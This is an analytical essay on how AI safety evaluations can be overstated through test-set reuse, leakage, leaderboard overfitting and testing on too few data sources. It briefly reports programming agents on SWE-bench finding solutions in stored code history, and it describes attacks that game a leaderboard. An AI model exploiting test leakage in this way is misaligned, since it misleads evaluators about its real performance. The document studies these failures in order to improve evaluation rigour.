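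The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 as the judge and no fixed list of categories. For the 11 models that appear in both, the ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, which is some reassurance because Anthropic competes with OpenAI. But Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models by "marking its own homework". They got nearly the same order with a second judge, o3, but that is also an OpenAI model.

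OpenAI's evidence is more credible because it registered its hypotheses publicly, reported that the main one failed, and published the rates for each category, so readers can check many of its conclusions. But the researchers who tested the Epic model could check more, because they had the patients' records and could apply their own definition of sepsis. To do the same for a chatbot, outside researchers would need their own grader and a sample of the real conversations, either from the developer or from an independent body that holds them.

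## Who should hold the test set, and how long does it stay unseen?

Even a secret test set stops being fresh once a developer uses its scores to choose between versions of a system. The winning score becomes too favourable, even if nobody on the team ever reads a test prompt.

### Choosing the best of twenty

Suppose a developer has 20 detectors, each right on 80% of all cases, and tests them on the same 200 prompts. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. If the detectors' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors too high, so the top-scoring detector will score about 85% on average but still be right on only 80% of new prompts.

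With 2,000 prompts, the expected winning score is only 81.7%. Similar detectors also make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. If the scores had a correlation of 0.75, the expected winning score on 200 prompts would be 82.6%.

Companies can test several versions of a model on a public leaderboard and publish the best result. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that one leading AI company did this with 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would have been about two standard errors too high.

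There is a standard correction if the developer fixes all k detectors before seeing any results. For n independent test cases, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the bound

chance that any of the k scores is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives a margin of error of √(ln(40k) / 2n) that covers all k scores at once. On 200 prompts, the margin is 12.9 points for 20 detectors and 16.8 points for 2,000. It grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of k.

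### When each result shapes the next detector

Developers rarely fix everything in advance. They test a detector, look at the score, change something and test again. This is adaptive reuse, and the bound above does not cover it because the later detectors depend on the test cases. Blum and Hardt show how much damage it can do with a simple attack on a leaderboard:

1. Submit k lists of random yes-or-no answers to the n test cases.
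2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each case, submit the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

Each remaining list matches the right answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. On a test of 200 prompts, the best of 200 random lists would score about 60% and the majority vote about 71%. With 800 lists, the scores would be about 61% and 86%. On any other prompts, the same procedure would do no better than chance.

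The inflation grows roughly as √(k/n), or as √(log k / n) for detectors fixed in advance. A larger test set reduces it in both cases. On 12,000 prompts, a vote based on 200 lists would score only about 53%. Few developers would mount this attack on purpose, but keeping whichever changes raise the score is a milder version of it.

### Rationing the feedback

A test's holder can slow this wear by revealing less. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a reusable holdout, a program that controls access to the held-out data. The program compares each detector's scores on the training data and the held-out data. It only confirms that the two are close if they are, and otherwise returns the held-out score with random noise added. A developer whose detectors do not overfit therefore learns very little about the held-out cases. The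 number of queries that the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out cases, n, as long as the number of times the developer overfits is at most proportional to n².

The proof assumes that the training and held-out cases come from the same population. With an external test set, most detectors would score worse on the held-out data simply because the source is new, so nearly every query would count against the limit. The holder could avoid this by giving developers a public sample from the new source to use in the comparison.

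Dwork and colleagues also show that shorter answers from the holder lead to less overfitting to the test set. If the holder says only whether a detector passed, there are at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences of ten answers, so a developer with a fixed procedure could submit at most 1,024 different detectors next. On 2,000 prompts, a margin of error that allows for all of them is 5.2 points, compared with 3.0 points for a single detector fixed in advance.

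Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set step. Suppose the step is one point and the best score so far is 84%. The Ladder still reports 84% for a detector that scores 84.6%, but it reports a rounded 86% for one that scores 86.2%. The best score can rise by a full point at most 100 times, which limits how much a developer can learn, however many detectors they submit.

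The Ladder's guaranteed error is of the order of (log(kn) / n)^(1/3). Leaving out constant factors, that is 35 points for k = 20 detectors on n = 200 prompts, and 10 points for the same detectors on 12,000 prompts, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful for a small test. The method did much better in experiments. It withstood a version of the majority-vote attack in simulation, and when Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a competition, the rankings barely changed. Because that competition had little overfitting, the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest but doesn't test whether it stops cheating.

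### Little overfitting on ImageNet and Kaggle

Large studies of actual practice have found much less damage from test set reuse than the worst case in theory. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost a decade. They took 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period and followed the original labelling instructions.

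When Recht and colleagues tested image classifiers on new images, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. Sampling error could explain at most about one point. The rest had to come from differences between the two populations of images or from reuse of the old test, an effect they call the adaptivity gap. Later classifiers lost slightly less than earlier ones. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best recent model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. If reuse had caused the drop, later classifiers should have lost more, because their designers had more old results to learn from. The models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover almost the original scores by choosing the easiest new images.

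*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) covers 120 competitions on the Kaggle platform, which splits each test set at random into two parts. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and scores on the private part decide the winner. Even among the top submissions, any overfitting to the public part typically accounted for less than one percentage point of accuracy.

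One possible reason, from Blum and Hardt, is that a competitor who uses the test set only to check whether a new submission clearly beats the last one is in effect following the Ladder's rule. However, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for the best model settings and found some overfitting of this kind in about 40% of them.

### Are safety tests like Kaggle competitions?

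The exceptions that Roelofs and colleagues found look a lot like safety tests. One competition had only 90 public test cases, and another had about 4,000 that came from only seven people. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, and the 3,000 JailbreakChat prompts in the study by Piet and colleagues contain only 76 different jailbreaks. A safety test can therefore provide much less independent evidence than its number of prompts suggests.

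Safety teams also get more feedback than Kaggle competitors, who see the test cases without labels and receive one score per submission. A safety team can read each prompt its model failed on and train the model on similar ones. Hiding the labels would not help, since everybody knows the right response to an AdvBench request is a refusal.

A stable ranking is of limited use for a safety claim. It can show which of two filters is better, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how many attacks the filter will miss. On ImageNet, the models kept their ranking even though every model's accuracy fell by more than ten points.

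The evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle is therefore reassuring about large tests of independent cases that return only a score. It is little help in judging a test of 100 prompts whose failures the developer reads and fixes.

### Ways to hold a test set

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, accept that reusing test sets did little harm to older benchmarks, but consider leakage the greater danger for language models. They compare several ways to prevent it. The table adds fully public tests and tests held by an independent body.

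| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully public | Anyone can check the labels and repeat the test | Developers can train on it | AdvBench |
| Public sample, private remainder | Outsiders can inspect typical cases | The remainder can leak when evaluators use it | AILuminate |
| Rotating | Fresh cases replace old ones, which the holder can publish | Difficulty may change between versions | LiveBench |
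| Sequestered with an independent body | The developer never receives the cases | The developer must hand over the model, and outsiders must trust the holder | AITE |

The holder of a rotating test can check whether its difficulty has changed by running one unchanged model on the old and new cases. Rotation gives less protection if the new cases come from public web pages, which may already be in a model's training data.

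The Konwinski Prize, a Kaggle contest that Sculley and colleagues describe, avoids this problem. Its organisers freeze the submitted models for three months and then test them on software problems that people reported during those months, so no competitor could have trained on them. A test-set holder could test detectors in the same way, on attacks collected after the submission date, although the results would arrive months later.

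### AILuminate's hidden prompts

AILuminate, which has 12,000 hidden prompts per language, is the largest safety test of the mixed kind described here. Version 1.0 covers 12 hazard categories, and MLCommons publishes results for English and French. AILuminate grades each system against a reference system. A grade of "Good" means 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violating responses as the reference, and "Poor" means more than three times as many. The top grade, "Excellent", requires a violation rate below 0.1%.

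On 12,000 prompts, that means at most 11 violating responses, so luck matters near the boundary. A system with a true violation rate of 0.12% would have about a 23% chance of getting the top grade. If a developer submitted five equally good versions with independent results, the chance that at least one would get the top grade would be about 73%. Limiting official attempts is therefore as important as keeping the prompts secret.

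According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, the hidden prompts come from the same suppliers as the practice prompts, so they are private but not external. A good official result therefore does not show how a system would handle prompts from other writers. It also does not show how the system would handle longer conversations, because every test consists of one prompt and one response.

Developers can also take an online practice test that uses the same private evaluator as the official one. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes the practice results as a very close approximation to the official test. The practice test helps developers find problems, but it also lets them tune a system to the evaluator's quirks, even though the official prompts stay hidden.

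AILuminate has a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, whose version 0.5 is a draft. MLCommons keeps that benchmark's attack texts secret for another reason, which is to avoid helping attackers.

### NIST's sequestered tests

In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which NIST itself holds the test data and runs the models. Data providers submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers submit models. NIST then publishes the models' scores with measures of uncertainty.

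AITE does not yet test safety properties. According to NIST's *AITE FAQ*, its first three tasks concern quantum dots (tiny electronic devices), genomics and events in videos. It started with results from a single model, listed as "Example Model 1" in NIST's *AITE Test Results*. NIST also warns against expecting results on these few tasks to carry over to new data.

The design could suit safety tests well, because a company with records of real attacks on its chatbot might be unwilling to publish them but willing to let NIST use them. NIST has used this approach in its face recognition tests, where it often kept the data secret even after an evaluation ended. But AITE's public leaderboard will give developers feedback on each model they submit, so without limits on resubmission, the tests could still become less reliable as developers tune their models to them.

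### What secrecy costs

Private tests can contain mistakes that outsiders cannot find. Researchers at Google DeepMind found incorrect labels and redundant questions in SimpleQA, a set of factual questions from OpenAI, and released a corrected version. They could do this because OpenAI had published the questions. If 5% of the labels in a private test are wrong, a perfect detector will score 95%, and its developer may never learn why.

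Secrecy also makes results harder to replicate. Sculley and colleagues accept this drawback, arguing that a result nobody can repeat exactly is better than one that leakage may have inflated. But public records can help reveal errors in the test procedure. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI, gives the example of SWE-bench, a test of programming agents in which agents could find solutions in the stored history of the code. Because the organisers had published the agents' logs, outsiders could later assess how much this had affected the results.

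A private test may leak when it is used. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, an evaluator normally has to send the developer the prompts in readable form. The developer may promise not to store them, but the evaluator has to trust that no employee or system will. Sculley and colleagues suggest treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone sends it to a model over a network, which would mean that a private test of such a model stays unseen for only one use.

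In a trial that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026, Trask and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on hidden AILuminate prompts inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts. The developer and the evaluator each check a signed record of the enclave's software before uploading anything. The developer then uploads the model, the evaluator uploads the prompts, and only summary results come out.

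The enclave reduces the need for trust but does not remove it. Trask and colleagues explain that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer could break the protection if they worked together. In this trial Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators had to trust the chip manufacturers not to help Google break the protection. CAISI recommends reading a model's responses to find cheating and faults in a test, but evaluators cannot do this when the enclave releases only summary results. An enclave also cannot stop adaptive reuse if the developer learns the score.

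### Private from whom?

A test set can be hidden from the public but available to the company whose models it tests. FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a well-known case. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored far higher on the benchmark than any earlier model. Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded it.

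OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, apart from a held-out set, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. In January 2025, after complaints that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about this access, Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open.

OpenAI's access to the problems does not show that it trained on them. But a company that promises not to train on problems can still use them to choose between versions of a model. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had done either. The held-out set was the right safeguard, provided that Epoch AI ran the test itself and reported the held-out score separately.

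Selling access or advice to the companies being tested can create a conflict of interest, as funding can. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, warns that an organisation that does this might shape a benchmark to suit those companies. The holder of a safety test should therefore disclose who paid for the test, who has seen the cases and how often each developer has taken it.

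### Opening part of the test

Outsiders can check much of what they need to without seeing the whole test. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the prompts and answers private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. They compare this to the SAT, a US college admission test whose questions are secret but whose specifications and validation studies are public.

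Outsiders also need to see some of the test cases. CAISI suggests sharing data on a representative subset of tasks, which lets others look for problems while the rest stays held out. Suppose a holder publishes 500 of 12,000 prompts, chosen at random, with their labels and the models' responses. If reviewers find that 5% of the labels are wrong, the rate in the whole test is probably between 3% and 7%. The subset has to be random because a holder who picks the examples could leave out the doubtful ones. The published prompts should no longer count towards later scores.

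A holder could extend this into a schedule by dividing 12,000 hidden prompts at random into six blocks of 2,000, using one block each year and publishing it afterwards. For a violation rate of 5%, the margin of error would be about 1 percentage point with one block and 0.4 points with the whole set. In return, each year's test would be new to developers, and outsiders could eventually check every label. The blocks would be equally difficult on average, so results from different years would be comparable. But by the sixth year the prompts would be at least five years old, and the holder would need to add recent attacks to learn how a system handles them.

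## How many sources or periods does a general claim need?

A test with thousands of prompts may draw on only a few sources. Prompts from one source tend to succeed or fail together because the same people or program wrote them in a similar style. For a claim about untested sources, the sample size is therefore the number of sources in the test, not the number of prompts.

Six of the datasets in Fomin's benchmark contain only attacks, 23,120 in total. When each dataset was left out of training in turn, the probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, 90.8% in AdvBench, 79.4% in Mosscap, 71.4% in LLMail, 55.8% in yanismiraoui and 42.8% in HarmBench. The pooled detection rate is 75.4%, with a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points by the usual standard error formula. None of the six rates falls within that margin of the pooled rate. The margin applies only to new prompts from the same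 six datasets in the same proportions, and 87% of the prompts come from just two of them.

### Two intervals

Write pᵢ for the detection rate on source i, nᵢ for its number of prompts and k for the number of sources. The average M gives each source equal weight, and the variance of the rates around it is

s² = the sum of (pᵢ − M)² / (k − 1)

A little of this variance is sampling error within each source. The rest is the between-source variance, which statisticians write as τ²:

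τ² ≈ s² − the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nᵢ

For the six datasets, M is 73.2% and s is 21.2 points. Sampling error accounts for only about 2 of the 448 squared points in s², so τ² is about 446. Testing more prompts from each dataset would hardly change it.

Two different 95% intervals follow from these figures:

- Interval for the average over all such sources: M ± t × s / √k
- Prediction interval for one new source: M ± t × √(τ² + s² / k)

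The multiplier t is 2.57 for six sources, which accounts for estimating the variance from so few. The average is therefore 73 ± 22, or about 51% to 95%. The prediction interval is 73 ± 59, or about 14% to 100% when capped at the maximum possible rate. Even after more than 23,000 prompts, we can say very little about what share of attacks the probe would catch in a seventh dataset.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. On the five datasets that contain only harmless prompts, the probe wrongly flagged an average of 6.5%, but the same calculation gives a rate of up to about 27% for a new harmless source.

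The prediction interval comes from meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from several studies. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) proposed it with a slightly larger multiplier, which would lower the 14% to about 10%. The version here follows the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence.

Researchers often misread the confidence interval for an average effect as applying to every setting. Riley, Higgins and Deeks (2011), in *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, checked 44 medical reviews that reported such an average, and none described it correctly. One of their examples combines 12 trials of hospital rehabilitation for older patients. On average, rehabilitation multiplied the odds of improvement by 1.36, with a confidence interval of 1.07 to 1.71. The prediction interval was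 0.70 to 2.64, so rehabilitation might not help in some settings.

Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, make the same distinction for language models. They used ten datasets to compare ways of identifying the emotion in a text. On average, the three best systems that needed no labelled examples scored 8 to 15 points higher than two classifiers fine-tuned on a different dataset. Piccolo and colleagues expect the advantage over one of the classifiers to hold on new datasets, but they claim the advantage over the other only for the datasets they tested.

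### How much is each prompt worth?

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a standard correction for prompts that come in groups:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the average number per group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If a developer writes 25 versions of each template and ρ is 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of n. If ρ is 1, each group counts as a single observation, as Miller points out.

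As the developer adds prompts to each group, the effective sample size approaches a limit of k / ρ. In the six datasets, ρ is about 0.23, so the limit is 6 / 0.23, or about 26. The 23,120 prompts therefore estimate the average over sources about as precisely as 26 prompts would if each came from a different source.

### Why six sources strain the method

The prediction interval assumes that rates on different sources roughly follow a normal distribution. That assumption cannot hold exactly here, because it gives an upper limit of 132%. Calculating the interval on the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every result between 0% and 100%, gives a range from about 4% to 99.8%. Six sources are too few to tell which interval is closer to the truth.

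The method also assumes that the sources are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results we have no reason to expect a higher rate on one than on another. That is doubtful here, because a similar dataset stays in training when AdvBench or HarmBench is left out, but not when Mosscap is. The new source must also be comparable to the six, so an interval based on public datasets may not cover the rate on a company's live traffic.

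Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated thousands of meta-analyses to test prediction intervals. In one scenario with five studies that differed substantially, the best method's 95% intervals covered about 95% of the true results on average, but 60% of the individual intervals covered more than 99%, and a few covered only 20% to 60%. Cochrane encourages prediction intervals when there are about five or more studies, but warns that they can be misleadingly wide or narrow when studies are few. The 14% figure is therefore rough, but its exact value does not affect the conclusion that six such varied results cannot support a general claim.

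### How many sources are enough?

The table shows the margins of error, in percentage points, if the standard deviation between sources stayed at 21 points.

| Sources tested | Margin for the average | Margin for one new source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53 | 105 |
| 6 | 22 | 59 |
| 10 | 15 | 50 |
| 20 | 10 | 45 |
| 50 | 6 | 43 |

Testing on more sources makes the average more precise, but the margin for one new source never falls below about 41 points. The developer can promise more only with a detector that performs more consistently across sources. If a detector caught 90% of attacks on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points, six sources would give a prediction interval of about 82% to 98%.

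A simpler calculation assumes that the sources are exchangeable but not that their results are normally distributed. If a developer has tested k sources, a new source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all k + 1, so the chance that it does worse than every tested source is 1 / (k + 1). With six sources that chance is one in seven, and with 19 it is 5%. About 20 sources is a reasonable target for a developer who wants to present the worst result so far as a likely floor. With five or six, the developer can show that results vary but can't say much about how bad the next one might be.

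### Periods come in order

Performance can drift in one direction over months or years, as it did in the Android study by Kan and colleagues, so time periods are not exchangeable. A prediction interval that ignores their order can miss such a trend, so the developer should show the results in chronological order.

A claim such as "this detector stays reliable for six months" needs several six-month trials. The developer could train one version on data up to January, another on data up to July and a third on data up to the following January, then test each on the next six months. This requires 18 months of data from after the first training cutoff and yields three observations. Piet and colleagues followed their main jailbreak detector from a single starting date, so their study provides one observation of a nine-month decline.

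### Objections to strict splits

Fomin acknowledges that held-out sources may not represent real use, which can make the result too pessimistic or too optimistic. For example, InjecAgent is irrelevant to a chatbot that uses no tools. The developer should choose sources that match the claim and publish a result for each, so that readers can ignore the results that don't apply to them. If the claim concerns only one product, a sample of that product's traffic is a better test than any collection of public datasets.

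Even a strict split may understate the gap when sources were made in similar ways, as happened with AdvBench and HarmBench. This did not happen everywhere, since leaving out related datasets together lowered scores by only 1.0 point for jailbreaks and 0.7 for hidden instructions. A developer can leave out related datasets first separately and then together, and count them as one source where the results differ a lot.

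Strict splits also hold back training data, which weakens the system under test, but the weaker versions are used only for measurement. Van Calster and colleagues recommend leaving out each study in turn while developing a medical model, and the developer can still train the final version on all the studies. The test then measures how well the training method works on a new source. It probably slightly underestimates how well the final version would do, because that version is trained on one more source.

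This reply works for probes, which Fomin could train in minutes. It does not work for a large language model if the developer can run safety training only once, because the developer then has to withhold some sources from the released model, which makes it less safe. A reasonable compromise is to withhold a few sources that least resemble known attacks, and add them to the next model's training after the test.

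### Is a model ever validated?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. They call a single external test "only a snapshot".

Their example of differences between places is a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with covid-19. Other researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, but the prediction interval for a new group was 0.63 to 0.87. For the ratio of actual to predicted deaths, the interval was 0.23 to 1.89, so in a new hospital the model might predict four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many.

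The same cases can be labeled differently depending on who or what judges them. Seven expert radiologists who looked for pneumonia in the same 100 chest X-rays all agreed on only 52. Safety evaluations have the same problem when different people or programs judge whether a response is harmful. A model's accuracy can also change over time. EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of death after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated deaths as the years passed.

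A developer who tests a detector on one outside dataset cannot estimate the between-source variance. In Fomin's benchmark, that developer could have reported 98.9% or 42.8%, depending on the dataset. Van Calster and colleagues question the rule in some journals that every new model needs an external test, because the rule encourages researchers to report one favourable setting. A single bad result is more informative than a single good one, because it refutes a claim that the detector works everywhere.

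They argue that even good results from dozens of places would not guarantee success in the next one. Taken literally, this standard would rule out almost any general claim about a product. Testing is still useful, though, and their practical advice is sound: test in many settings, test again locally before use, then monitor the model and update it. Collins and colleagues add that the word "validated" can wrongly suggest approval for use. It is better to say where and when a system was tested and how much the results varied.

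The table lists four kinds of claim and the test that can support each. None of these tests measures resistance to an attacker who adapts to the system.

| Claim | Split that can support it | What counts as the sample size |
|---|---|---|
| It works on more cases from the same population | Random split that keeps related cases together | Independent cases, or groups of related cases |
| It will keep working in a later period | Test cases that all arose after everything used to build the system | Periods, or starting dates for a claim about how long it lasts |
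| It works on new sources | Each source left out in turn, or several external test sets | Sources |
| It works in real use of one product | Representative sample of that product's traffic, kept out of training and tuning | Independent users or conversations, spread over several periods |

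## What should a safety evaluation report say about its test data?

A reader can't tell from the phrase "held-out data" alone which kind of test a developer ran, because developers use it for very different tests. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that the company had held out the data so that no model would have seen it before. The official test splits in Fomin's benchmark of malicious prompts were also held out, but they came from the same sources as the training data.

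### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places obligations on companies that develop general-purpose AI models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes one way to meet them. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), applies only to the most advanced models. The chapter's chairs expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies. Those companies must assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

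Companies that sign commit to evaluations with three qualities, which the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, defines:

- Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting. A company might show this with large enough samples, checks for spurious correlations, and measures that keep test data out of training, such as train-test splits and respect for canary strings.
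- External validity means that the test is a suitable stand-in for the model's behaviour outside it. Relevant evidence includes how the test differs from real-world conditions and how varied it is.
- Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Internal validity is how well a test estimates Err(P), the error on cases like those in the test. External validity is how close Err(P) is to Err(Q), the error in actual use. The Code is right to require both, because a test can have one without the other.

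It is much less demanding about the evidence. The glossary states that a list beginning with "including" is a required minimum, but the list of ways to show internal validity begins with "e.g.", so every entry is optional. One entry is a train-test split, and a random split of a single pool qualifies. A company could cite such a split as evidence of internal validity even if the pool was full of near-copies. The list doesn't mention separating cases by source or date.

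The Code is not itself a law, but the European Commission offers companies that sign it less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance some other way. Samwald and colleagues note that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025. According to the timetable in SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Commission's AI Office can enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for models already on the market.

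### Guidance from NIST and the international network

In January 2026, NIST's centre for testing AI (then called CAISI, now CAISSI) published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance on choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. NIST took comments until the end of March but does not seem to have published a final version, and international guidance from July still links to the draft.

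The NIST AI 800-2 draft focuses on capabilities, meaning what a model can do, but notes that many of its practices also suit other properties. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators consider publishing the result for each test item as well as the average, and that they qualify their claims. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft also covers contamination, warning that a model with internet access during a test may look up the answers.

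The July guidance comes from a network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. Such evaluators often try many prompts and settings to bring out a model's full ability. If they do this on the same questions that they use for the final result, they will overstate that ability, which the network calls "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work. It recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

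| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 items | Trying things out by hand |
| Tuning | 70–80% of items | Choosing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of items | The final result only |

Evaluators should not look at the evaluation set while tuning, and they should document how they assigned items to each set. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of a set usually matters more. The percentages would work badly for many safety tests. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, so an evaluator who followed them might keep only 20 for the final result. If a model complied with 15% of requests, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points, compared with 7 points for all 100. With 12,000 prompts, the percentages could assign 9,000 to tuning, which is more than most evaluators would need.

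The three-way split prevents one specific error. All three sets normally come from the same benchmark, so the final result still estimates Err(P).

The guidance also excludes most tests of safety properties. It does not cover tests of safeguards (such as refusing harmful requests and blocking malicious prompts), tests of how a model tends to behave (such as whether it deceives users), or tests of agents. It does not cover how to interpret results either. The three-way split would suit some of the excluded tests well. For example, if an evaluator rewrites a jailbreak until it works on 50 harmful requests, the success rate on those 50 will be too high, which makes the model look less safe than it is. The evaluator should measure the finished jailbreak on other requests.

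*STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more specific standard for the reports that developers publish about their models, starting with benchmarks for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. The team consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to write it. The standard is meant to let the public see what these evaluations test, how developers run them and how the results affect decisions.

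How much contamination matters depends on what the result is used to show, because a leak can make a model look either more dangerous or safer. A model that has trained on a biology benchmark will score higher and look more dangerous, so a low score is still good evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability, even if some of the questions leaked. On a test of refusals, a leak makes the model look safer, so the developer has to rule it out.

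### What scientists ask of each other

Researchers in other fields have used reporting checklists for much longer. One collection for health research contains more than 500. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*, drew on three earlier checklists to write one for any science that uses machine learning. The three were TRIPOD, for models that predict patients' health, CLAIM, for AI in medical imaging, and a checklist for a leading machine-learning conference, NeurIPS. REFORMS has 32 items, and several concern the test data directly. Researchers should report:

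- the population that their claim is about, and why the test data represents it
- the sources of the training and test data, separately, and when someone collected them
- how they split the data, and how many cases of each class are in each part
- how they dealt with duplicates and related cases, such as several scans of one patient
- evidence that the result holds elsewhere, and settings where they do not expect it to hold

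The checklist is much more specific than the EU's Code. It reflects a consensus among 19 researchers, which shows what experts consider important but not that using it prevents errors.

Kapoor and colleagues wrote the REFORMS checklist for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. They exclude most commercial uses of prediction, partly because a company can often see whether its predictions come true, which is a better test than any checklist. An online shop, for example, soon learns whether a customer clicked on an advertisement. But the developer of a prompt filter doesn't learn about most of the attacks the filter misses, because nothing flags them. A safety claim, like a scientific one, also uses results on some cases to support a conclusion about many others. The reasons for a checklist therefore apply to safety evaluations at least as strongly as to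 science.

Kapoor and colleagues give one encouraging example of a checklist changing what researchers do. About half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with code and data. The organisers introduced a checklist the next year that recommended including them, and the share rose to more than 75%. Some of this rise might have happened anyway, because sharing code was becoming more common. It is also easier for readers to see whether a paper comes with code than whether a test set contains near-copies of the training data.

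### A minimum list

The list below combines items from REFORMS and the guidance for language models with research findings on leakage, unseen sources and later data. No standards body has adopted it. A good report also contains margins of error, code and model settings, but the list leaves them out because existing guidance already covers them.

1. The claim, and the population it covers. Nobody can test the claim that a filter "works", but a developer can test whether it catches 80% of attacks on a particular chatbot over the next three months. The choice of claim also determines which harms the test can detect. The National Fair Housing Alliance tried out NIST's draft by testing whether language models steer home buyers towards different areas according to race. In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), it concludes that the highest-stakes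 decisions are about what to measure and why. A test with no cases of discrimination provides no evidence about discrimination, however carefully the developer split the data.

2. The source and date of the cases, and who or what labelled them. Without dates, readers cannot tell whether the test cases are newer than the training data. If a language model judged the responses, the report should give its exact version. NFHA warns that a provider may withdraw a judge model, and the evaluator then cannot repeat the test in the same way. Mistakes in the labels matter too. The Princeton researchers found that errors in the answer key of a customer-service benchmark made AI agents look overconfident when the agents had in fact been right.

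3. The unit and the rule of the split. The unit might be a prompt, an author, a template or a whole dataset, and the rule might be chance, date or source. The choice can change the result completely, as it did for the hate-speech detectors that Arango and colleagues examined. REFORMS also asks for the number of individuals as well as the number of rows, so that readers can see how many cases are independent.

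4. Every training cut-off. This means the last date of the base model's training text, of any later training data and of the data used for tuning. With all three dates, readers can check that the test cases are newer than everything used to build the system.

5. The checks for overlap. The report should describe the method, the data searched, the number of copies found and what the developer did with them. Developers who use another company's language model usually can't search its training data, and should say so. They can at least name their own training datasets, as Protect AI did for its prompt-injection detector.

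6. How often anyone used the test set. The best score of many versions is too favourable, so readers need to know how many versions the developer tested. The count need not be extra work. The international network already advises evaluators to tag the log of each run as debugging, development or final, and somebody only has to add up the tags.

7. Results for each source and period, beside the score from the random split. An average can hide a source on which the detector fails, and the comparison shows how far performance falls on unfamiliar data. A table with the source, date, label and outcome of every case would be better still, because readers could then calculate the results for any group they care about. The table does not have to include the text of the prompts.

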